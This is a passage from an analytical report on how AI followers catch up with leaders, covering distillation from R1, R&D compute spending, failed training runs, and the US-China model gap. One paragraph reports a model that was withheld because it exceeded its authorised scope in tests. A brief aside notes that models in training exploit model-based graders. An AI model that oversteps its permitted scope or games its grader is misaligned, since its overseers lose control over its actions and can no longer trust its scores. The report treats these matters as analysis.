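| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student model scored below its teacher, R1, on every test, and the smaller students did worse. But R1's answers helped them greatly. *DAPO* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using reinforcement learning without R1's answers, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024. That is about 26 points below the student of the same size.

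AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the score from a single run is unreliable. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the largest student repeatedly and got scores from 60% to 80%, averaging about 71%. On its luckiest runs, the student matched its teacher's reported average.

Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. Jujie He and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, trained the 32-billion-parameter student on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose to 82.2%, 2.4 points above R1's. It also beat R1 on AIME 2025 and did about as well at programming. The lead on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem, so the result is better evidence that a student can match its teacher than that it can far surpass it.

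R1 was also no longer the frontier when Skywork's student model surpassed its teacher. Skywork published its report in May 2025, a month after OpenAI had released the stronger o3, so the team knew that higher scores were possible and could also read how DeepSeek had trained R1.

Still, a follower that had reached parity partly by distillation would not have to stop there, because a student model can surpass its teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which can be better than anything in the teacher's answers. Interconnects explains that producing these attempts takes most of the compute in this kind of training, and that another model can't supply them. It adds that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because it had learned from Opus so well.

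How far reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on the grader. Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to grade reasoning tasks, because models in training learn to exploit graders that are themselves models. They consider reinforcement learning an unsolved problem for tasks that can't be checked reliably, such as writing. Moshkov's team had a related difficulty with grading proofs. Their system's verifier and a separate jury of models both gave its olympiad entry about 32 points, two more than the official graders did, and both overrated its attempts at the same two problems.

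While a follower is behind, it can use the leader's model as a grader. Moshkov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to measure how well their model was learning. A follower that had passed the leader would have no stronger model to grade its work. It could keep improving at programming or formal proofs, where a program can check the result, but it would have more trouble with tasks where judging an answer takes as much skill as writing one.

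### Could they have done it alone?

Fast copying shows that reaching a known target takes little effort, but not whether the copiers could have found the target themselves. Their progress after catching up depends on that ability.

Some evidence suggests that the copiers were already close. Baker's group had come second at CASP14. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in early 2024, months before o1 appeared. The Chinese company ByteDance described its Seed-Prover system in the same month as the 2025 olympiad. Seed-Prover writes proofs in a formal language and, as Shao and colleagues note, also solved five of the six problems.

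Commercially available models already had much of the ability needed for olympiad gold. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used careful prompts to make public models check and revise their proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five problems. When the researchers instead picked the best of 32 attempts, the same models scored between 21% and 38%. Someone would probably have tried this procedure of checking and revising before long, even if OpenAI and DeepMind had announced nothing.

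However, all three copiers had most of their skills and equipment before the leader's announcement and had not yet matched the result. Baker's group improved greatly within months of hearing DeepMind's five ideas, which suggests that the ideas mattered. Epoch AI also observes that the transformer, the laws relating model performance to scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, companies with a great deal of compute. A fair guess is that the copiers would have reached these results on their own, perhaps a year or two later. These cases can't show how long they would have taken to reach a result further from their existing work.

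Published replications are also a biased sample, because teams seldom publish failed ones. *DAPO* describes a replication that nearly failed. Its researchers applied the plain version of R1's published algorithm to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reached 47%. After adding five techniques, including changes to how training treated overlong answers, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. A team that had stopped at 30% would probably not have published a paper.

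The published cases are also the fastest ones. If ten teams try to copy a result and each has a 5% chance of succeeding in any month, each team needs 20 months on average, but the first success comes after about two and a half. The time to the first success is the right estimate for when *any* follower will reach parity, but it is far too optimistic as a forecast for one company.

A follower also has to match more than one result. Guo and colleagues say that R1, though strong in mathematics, couldn't use tools such as search engines and was not much better than V3 at software engineering. If a company had a one-in-four chance each month of completing a given result, that result would take four months on average. If parity required ten separate results, each with those odds, completing them all would take about 11 months on average, even if the company had enough people and chips to work on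 them at once.

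## What frontier AI research costs without a known target

The teams that copied AlphaFold 2 and o1 knew that the result they were aiming for was achievable. A developer at the frontier also pays for experiments that lead nowhere. Few companies disclose this spending, but leaked figures and stock market filings allow rough estimates.

### Experiments and final runs

The training run that produces a released model follows smaller trial runs, the generation of artificial training data, basic research and work on models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing for research and development (R&D) cost $5 billion in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final runs of released models. The $5 billion is based on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1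 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. The documents date from September 2024, so part of the total is a projection.

MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) disclosed their own compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the likely cost of the final runs for the models each company had released. They converted computation into money with the formula

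cost = FLOP / (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
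| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two followers, spent a surprising amount on everything except final runs. If guidance lets a company skip many experiments, final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax fits that prediction to some extent, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to about 12% without them. Epoch AI concludes that what followers learn from leaders isn't enough to remove the cost of experiments. Even a company that knew the method on the day a rival released a model would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and companies usually have to find out for themselves which details matter.

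These shares are uncertain. Z.ai's figure covers only the computing services it bought from others, so its total was probably higher and the share for final runs lower. Chips also stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments take up a smaller share of the computation than of the money. Some of the remaining spending goes to preparation, such as generating training data, that a company would need even if it knew exactly what to build.

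A similar split also doesn't mean that guidance is worth little. Suppose that what a developer gets from its budget is proportional to

*E*^α × *F*^(1 − α)

where *E* is spending on experiments and *F* is spending on final runs. The best plan is then to spend a fraction α of the budget on experiments. If guidance makes every experiment *g* times as useful, the result is multiplied by *g*^α, but the best fraction is still α. With an α of 0.88, close to Z.ai's actual split, guidance that made experiments four times as useful would be worth as much as multiplying the whole budget by 3.4, and the accounts would look the same. Followers evidently find experiments worth paying for, but the split alone can't tell us how much guidance saves them.

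The absolute sums differ far more than the shares. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final training runs, roughly 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Some of that difference probably reflects guidance, but OpenAI was also building more capable models and more kinds of product.

### What the newer accounts add

TechSpot reports that OpenAI's total R&D spending, including salaries, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing. These figures, which don't separate final training runs from experiments, come from audited accounts that the *Financial Times* obtained, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

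Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing comes closer. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, the share was about half. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and does not publish a further breakdown, so outsiders can't repeat the Epoch AI calculation for it.

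The followers' budgets have grown too, from a much lower base. MiniMax (2026) reported R&D expenses of $296.9 million for the first half of 2026, up from $124.3 million a year earlier, and attributed the increase mainly to cloud computing for training. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on R&D in the same six months, a third more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). At the exchange rate Denain and Wu used, that is about $296 million. Anthropic's computing for research and internal use cost about 20 times as much as either company's entire R&D.

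The cost of a model's final training run has become a worse guide to its total development cost. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although its final run was smaller. A follower that budgets only for a final run of the same size could therefore badly underestimate the cost of the next model.

### Large runs that disappointed

Most experiments are small, so a failure costs little. A final training run puts far more money at risk, and GPT-4.5 is the best-known example of one with a poor return. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for the model, then called Orion, and that each had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and removed it from its API that July.

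Epoch AI assumes the final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which would put the cost at roughly $390 million. That is about four-fifths of the estimated cost of all OpenAI's final runs for the year.

GPT-4.5 improved on its predecessor, GPT-4o. On AIME 2024, the mathematics competition used to compare R1 and o1, OpenAI reported a score of 36.7%, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%. But o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87.3%. OpenAI had paid for much more pretraining just as reinforcement learning was turning out to be a cheaper way to improve on such tasks, which nobody could have been sure of before trying both.

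Competitors learned from the result at almost no cost. A leader's disappointments can also guide followers by helping them avoid expensive mistakes. A follower that moved past the leader would have to pay for its own mistakes. One run on the scale of GPT-4.5 would have used up nearly three years of MiniMax's R&D compute budget. Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute can take risks on unusual methods because their runs are small, while leaders tend to stay with recipes they trust. A follower that took the lead would need larger runs and might become more cautious for the same reason.

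Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters, in April 2025 while it was still in training, but never released it. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release, and Meta's leaders later discussed abandoning it for a closed model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, blamed poor data, weak coordination between teams, and several technical choices, including a way of dividing up long texts that damaged reasoning and a change of method partway through training. Meta hasn't confirmed this account.

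Behemoth's final run may have been cheaper than GPT-4.5's. If it trained on 30 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of 6 × 288 billion active parameters × 30 trillion tokens gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip, so the run would have taken about 37 million chip-hours and cost $55 million to $110 million at the same prices. Not all of that money was wasted, because Meta used Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models.

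A developer can also withhold a model that works. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed. OpenAI had still found a way to train a more capable model, and may use what it learned in the next one. Counting Astra as a failed search would exaggerate how hard it is to raise capability, and would hide the fact that a follower with looser safety standards might release a similar model. Safety and capability aren't entirely separate, though, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also less useful to customers.

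These examples don't establish a failure rate, because companies have little reason to announce runs that went badly. If one large run in three fails, a developer pays for 1.5 runs per success on average. If guidance reduces the failure rate to one in ten, it pays for 1.1. Working without guidance then costs about 35% more. Failures of large runs alone would therefore raise the cost of reaching the frontier moderately, unless they were much more common than public reports indicate.

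### Learning by trial and error

American frontier developers now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to an article in *The Economist* that Hindustan Times republished. The article doesn't give a source for the figure or specify whether the total includes serving customers. The figure is more plausible if the total covers only research and training, because half of all Anthropic's computing, for example, would be between two-thirds and three-quarters of what it didn't use to serve paying customers.

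A model that learns from a stronger model's answers gets a correction at every token, since the answer shows what should come next. In reinforcement learning, a model gets one score for a whole answer, and the score doesn't show which step was wrong. When the model can't yet solve a problem, it may write many answers before it produces one worth learning from.

If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem, as R1 did in training, there is an 85% chance that all 16 fail. When all 16 fail, the grader gives them the same score, so under a method that rewards attempts for scoring above the group's average, the model learns nothing from that problem.

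Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Training on a stronger model's 5,000-token solution therefore takes about 30,000 operations per parameter. A model that has to find the solution itself, and succeeds once in 100 attempts of that length, first generates 500,000 tokens, which takes about a million operations per parameter. Finding and learning from its own solution then takes about 34 times as much compute as learning from the stronger model's. If it succeeds in half its attempts, it needs only about 1.7 times as much.

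This simple sum leaves out generating the stronger model's answer and any training on failed attempts. It also assumes that chips work equally well in both cases. In practice they are less efficient when a model generates text, because they produce it token by token and spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, their main text assumes 5 to 20% and their appendix 1 to 10%, so even specialists are uncertain about the cost of this work.

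A teacher therefore helps a model most on the problems it can hardly ever solve alone, which also matter most for advancing the frontier. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the training method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the most that distillation could have saved in that case.

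Followers can't avoid trial and error altogether. The work on models distilled from R1 showed that a model usually needs its own reinforcement learning to match or pass its teacher, so followers already have the graders, practice tasks and software for it. After parity, they would need to do much more reinforcement learning, on harder problems.

Chinese companies may find out what research without a known target costs before they reach parity. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and it has since said that new defences reduced how much they could collect by 90 to 99%. Anthropic doubts that the defences will work for long. If they do last, the affected companies will have to replace purchased answers with their own experiments, and the extra expense might appear in the next accounts from MiniMax, which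 Anthropic has accused of distillation.

### How quickly a known level gets cheaper

Researchers estimate catch-up algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance already achieved, by comparing models from different years with similar scores. Their estimates vary widely.

Ho and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined models' scores with estimates of their training compute and put the fall at about sixfold a year. Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, got a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the lines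 gave 60-fold a year, and their median gave 16-fold. Scher called the analysis quick and possibly mistaken, and expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Scher's lines are based on few models and cover a short period that includes the arrival of reasoning models. Some of the record-holders are probably small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train those larger models. 60-fold is therefore a poor estimate of how fast methods improve, but it may be a fairly good estimate for a follower, who doesn't have to train the larger models either.

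*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measures what users pay to run a model that achieves a given score. That price has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explain part of the fall. The researchers tried to remove both effects and attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. This figure is only loosely comparable with the others, because a model can become cheap to run without becoming cheap to train.

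The next table applies these rates to a hypothetical model whose final run cost $400 million, assuming computing prices stay the same. It uses the threefold rate for training only to show what a slow fall would mean.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost to match after seven months | Cost to match after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $211 million | $133 million |
| 6-fold | $141 million | $67 million |
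| 16-fold | $79 million | $25 million |
| 60-fold | $37 million | $7 million |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, reaching last year's level takes a sixth of the compute it did then. A follower whose compute stayed fixed at a sixteenth of the leader's would be able to match the leader's final training run after about 19 months. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, it would take eight months.

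The same discount doesn't apply to a level that nobody has reached. A fall in price has to be measured from a first price, and an unreached level has none. Some of the causes of the discount are also missing, because nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist or remove the unnecessary parts of a recipe before finding one that works.

More efficient training methods presumably make models beyond the frontier cheaper too, if the methods still work at that scale, which is one reason companies test ideas at several sizes. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier, where better algorithms let the largest runs achieve more. If half of a sixfold yearly fall, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from such general improvements and the rest from having a model to copy, a follower beyond parity would still gain about 2.4-fold a year. That half is an assumption, because no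 study has established the division.

The difference also shows up in staff. In an OpenAI video about GPT-4.5 from April 2025, Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten people could do it, while GPT-4.5 had needed hundreds. The smaller team would have OpenAI's software and two years of further research, which an outside follower would have only in part. But both figures come from one company, so differences in talent or equipment between rivals can't explain the gap.

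### How much more unguided work might cost

Some of this evidence gives rough ratios of unguided to guided costs, though none of it compares the same project with and without guidance. For each dollar it spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $10.40 on R&D compute in total, Z.ai spent $8.10 and MiniMax spent $4.40. If guidance explained the whole difference, unguided work would cost 1.3 times as much as Z.ai's and 2.4 times as much as MiniMax's. If a perfectly guided company could skip everything except the final run, unguided work would cost about ten times as much as guided work.

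| Basis of the estimate | Unguided cost as a multiple of guided cost |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending pattern against Z.ai's | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's spending pattern against MiniMax's | 2.4 |
| Research costs in the older imitation studies | 1.5 to 5 |
| Distillation across many abilities | Several times, for the training it replaces |
| All of OpenAI's R&D compute against final runs alone | 10 |

The low figures probably understate the difference, because a company can spend the money that guidance saves on other experiments. A ratio of ten is too high for any real follower, since both Chinese companies evidently needed many experiments of their own. But it isn't a strict upper limit, because distillation can make the final run cheaper too. A ratio between 1.5 and 5 seems most likely for general capability, but that is a judgement, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 1.3 to 10.

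If a follower's research becomes five times as expensive, its progress may slow by less than a factor of five, because research has diminishing returns to spending. Parrack's rough estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast implies that speed rises with about the square root of spending. On that assumption, a follower that had been matching the leader's pace and kept the same budget would slow to 88% of that pace if costs rose by a factor of 1.3, 45% if by a factor of 5, and 32% if by a factor of 10. A further year's progress at the leader's old pace would then take it about 14, 27 or 38 months, respectively.

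## What the measured gap between American and Chinese models shows

Chinese AI companies have followed American ones for almost four years, and several organisations measure how far behind they are. Because these measurements track real followers, they might show how much a follower's progress depends on its leader. In late 2026, American companies cut off part of what Chinese companies had been learning from, which was close to an experiment on this question.

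### The record since 2023

American companies have built every model that has led the ECI since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Part of that range comes from the timing of releases. A follower's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a stronger model, and then it drops. In Epoch AI's scores for 2025, for example, a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released on 25 July scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had been the first model to pass that level, on 16 April, so the lag was a little over three months. (Epoch AI's stated minimum is four months, perhaps because it revises scores as new results come in.) Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released new flagships between September and December, but each scored about 145. By the middle of December the lag had more than doubled to eight months, well before American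 companies tightened their defences against distillation in 2026.

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a report by the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that the lag has been consistent since early 2025 and that a cycle of a few months from distillation to release explains this better than independent innovation does. But the lag has varied between three and eight months, which isn't very consistent. Even a steady lag wouldn't prove that distillation is the cause, because followers in the growth models settle at a steady distance behind the leader whatever they learn from it.

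### Why the readings differ

Broad measures of general capability give similar results. In December, *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware.

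Estimates for a single model vary more, partly because of who measures it. DeepSeek says its V4 model trails the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* gives a lag of around eight months for Chinese and open-weight models, citing an evaluation of V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. A developer can choose which benchmarks to report and train its model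 towards them, while an outside evaluator can use problems the developer hasn't seen.

The gap also depends on the field. Kimi K3 reached first place on a coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July, and Moonshot claimed that it was comparable to Claude Fable. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. scaling01's estimate for general capability, 4.4 to 5.3 months, falls between the two.

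The smallest gaps come from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). By March 2026, Anthropic led ByteDance by 1,503 points to 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The often-quoted gap of 2.7% is this 39-point lead divided by 1,464, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Arena's points work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that users should prefer the American answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 85% for a 300-point lead. The gap did shrink, but users asking everyday questions may not notice that the best models still differ in difficult skills.

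All these estimates date American models from their public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap to account for American models still in internal use, since there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. With that adjustment, the average gap was already about nine months before anyone restricted distillation.

### An estimate of what distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how far behind Chinese companies would be without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the institute derived the 13-month lead mentioned earlier from the past relation between compute and capability and the leading American companies' sixteenfold compute advantage, which already counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, relying on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller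 models on R1's answers. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI measures. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the institute based its analysis on the ECI.

DeepSeek's experiments are a rough guide to what a Chinese company gains from distilling Claude or GPT. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could give the students its full reasoning, while American companies now hide their models' full reasoning. The published scores cover mathematics and science questions. The students were also much smaller than the teacher, and IFP itself points out that a student benefits less the smaller it is relative to its teacher. ChinaTalk calls the available evidence useful but scarce.

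The conversion from compute to months is rough too. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth 3.25 months. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute to train as GPT-5, which should have put it more than nine months ahead. But it scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5, which OpenAI released only a month later. These estimates cover final training runs, while the institute compares total compute, but the example shows how far a single company can be from the general relation.

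The institute's estimates have also changed. In August it associated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about eight months, and thought that stopping distillation could add another seven, for a total of about 15. Its later estimate associates a sixteenfold advantage with a lead of 13 months, which implies about 11 months for a tenfold advantage.

Other estimates seem to support the 6.5-month figure, but they aren't fully independent. The Institute for Progress (IFP) took the seven-month figure in its August report from a "US industry estimate", and the American companies have an interest in action against distillation. In an *Economist* article republished by Hindustan Times, Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. His centre is affiliated with IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The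 Case for DUV Controls*.

Several specialists expect distillation to have a smaller effect. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote in testimony to Congress in April that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. Interconnects says it can help a company catch up much faster, but calls the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February "very mixed".

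### Sixteenfold, ninefold or less

The answer also depends heavily on the compute ratio, and published ratios compare different things. 80,000 Hours writes that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but according to ChinaTalk, that figure compares leading companies. Parrack's study for Forethought gives a ratio of about nine for the two countries as a whole, and IFP's August report gives about ten.

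The national and company figures can both be right, because the leading American companies may use a larger share of their country's AI compute than the leading Chinese companies use of theirs. If those shares were, hypothetically, 40% and 22.5%, a ninefold national advantage would become a sixteenfold advantage for the leading companies (9 × 40 / 22.5).

The ratio between single companies can be much lower because many American companies share the national total. The table shows the lag implied by the same 3.25 months per doubling for Parrack's ratio for single laboratories, the national ratio in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, and the larger ratios, alongside an actual lag of 6.5 months.

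| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone | Months left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | One leading laboratory in each country (Parrack) | 5.9 months | None |
| 5 | National stocks of advanced chips in 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 7.5 months | 1 |
| 9 | Countries (Parrack) | 10.3 months | 3.8 |
| 10 | Countries (IFP, August 2026) | 10.8 months | 4.3 |
| 16 | Leading companies (IFP's later estimate, from ChinaTalk) | 13 months | 6.5 |

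There is a good case for using the ratio for single laboratories, because one company trains each model. But American companies learn from one another, so the compute of the whole group matters too. By this method, distillation could be worth anything from almost nothing to half the lead, and the institute's figure of 6.5 months is at the top of that range.

### What 13 months can't tell us

ChinaTalk thinks fast-following is worth more than the 6.5 months gained from distillation, because Chinese companies also benefit in the other ways described earlier. For instance, a company that waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price for the same training data can spend the savings on something else. Yet ChinaTalk's summary puts China 13 to 14 months behind without any fast-following, which is roughly the seven-month average gap plus the 6.5 months for distillation alone. If the other channels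 help at all, the total should be higher.

The institute's 13-month figure comes from converting compute into time, which assumes that both sides have equally good methods and differ only in compute. Chinese companies have contributed many such methods, but ChinaTalk, drawing on an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, considers it unlikely that companies with little compute would find improvements faster than those with a lot. A follower that had to develop all its own methods, without learning from others, would presumably fall more than 13 months behind.

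More importantly, the 13-month gap is measured against a leader that keeps advancing. For a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute to reach the leader's current level in 13 months, compute and efficiency together must multiply its effective resources by about 13 a year. If methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the company's compute must slightly more than double each year.

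If the leader stops and the follower catches up, the follower's compute may continue to double, but it will lose the part of the sixfold improvement that came from the leader's work. If it could manage a 2.4-fold improvement without a leader, as assumed earlier, it would advance at about 65% of the old speed and need 18 months to make a year's progress. If its compute also stopped growing, that would take almost three years. A different assumption about the source of better methods would change both figures but not the 13-month lag.

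The *Economist* article compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but can't overtake it. The comparison implies that Chinese progress would stop if American progress did, which goes too far because Chinese companies have researchers and chips of their own. The measured lag shows how far Chinese models trail American ones, but we would also need to know how fast Chinese companies could advance without American models to follow.

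### The distillation restrictions of 2026

Cutting off distillation should help show what drives Chinese models' progress. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate. The campaigns it reported in September were more than ten times as large.

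Anthropic and OpenAI defend against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning, using automatic classifiers to flag attempts to extract it, and checking any reasoning that users send back to their systems. They also moved to close an exploit, discovered in August, that had exposed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic's measures may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. These defences led to the 90 to 99% cut in collected data that Anthropic reported. OpenAI says that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

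Those percentages measure access to data, so they don't show how much less Chinese models learn. CNAS (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that labs keep the gains from each generation of distilled models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some also sell their users' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

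Programming is especially hard to protect. When Claude edits a file or runs a test, the developer can see what it did even if its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese company can check the code by running it. Of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report, about 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign that focused on programming agents.

Distillation is also widespread. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Thousands of small users are harder to detect than a few large campaigns.

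Chinese companies can also replace the lost data by hiring people to write examples. Beren, whose company, Zyphra, also distils, says developers prefer distillation because hiring writers is slow and expensive. China has plenty of experts who could do the work. If that is right, the restrictions will raise costs and cause delays, but their effect will fade as a domestic data industry grows.

### How large an effect to expect

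Even if the restrictions ended distillation completely and the Institute for Progress is right about its value, the lag would double only after a long time. A follower that loses a source of guidance keeps the capabilities it already has, and falls further behind only because it now improves more slowly than the leader.

The linear model from the section on imitation and innovation gives an idea of how fast the lag would grow. If the same three followers, each seven months behind, got half as much guidance from each point of the gap, their eventual lag would double. The table shows how much longer the lag would become.

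| Own pace (points a year) | Added lag after three months | Added lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 7.5 | 0.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 1.1 months | 3.5 months |

The weaker a follower is on its own, the faster it would fall behind under the restrictions, so measuring how fast it falls behind could in principle show its own pace. But the measurements aren't accurate enough yet, since all of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty around Kimi K3's score. The effect would be even smaller if distillation helps less than the institute thinks, or if the restrictions don't fully work.

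### Whether the gap widened

The "nine months" figure in late 2026 was a forecast. Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap would grow from between three and six months to an estimated nine if curbs on distillation held back Chinese models further. The three-to-six-month figure is Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models. General measurements near the end of the year put the gap at six to seven months, no larger than the average since 2023.

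A real nine-month reading wouldn't have been alarming either. If no Chinese model released after July had been better than Kimi K3, K3's lag of about five months would have grown to nine or ten by early December just because time had passed.

The Artificial Analysis index seems to show a larger change since the summer, but part of it may come from a change in the index's method. In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests, including one that measures how often a model invents facts, and Chinese models did slightly worse on them.

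American models had also improved quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third on the index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released better models. The restrictions can't explain the fall, since Moonshot had already finished K3. When the leading models improve suddenly, the gap in points widens immediately, but the backward-looking lag doesn't change at first.

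Delays to Chinese models are better evidence of an effect, though their causes overlap. The unnamed source who partly blamed distillation safeguards for GLM-5.5's missed November release also thought the new US chip rule might push it into 2027, according to The Business Times. Tom's Hardware, citing the same Reuters reporting, attributes the delay to scarcer chips. Cloud companies may well have become cautious before the rule took effect. GLM-5.5 might also have been late anyway because of its size, about 3 trillion parameters compared with 750 billion in the model behind Z.ai's GLM-5.4.

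Moonshot is even harder to judge. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next one wasn't due until January 2027.

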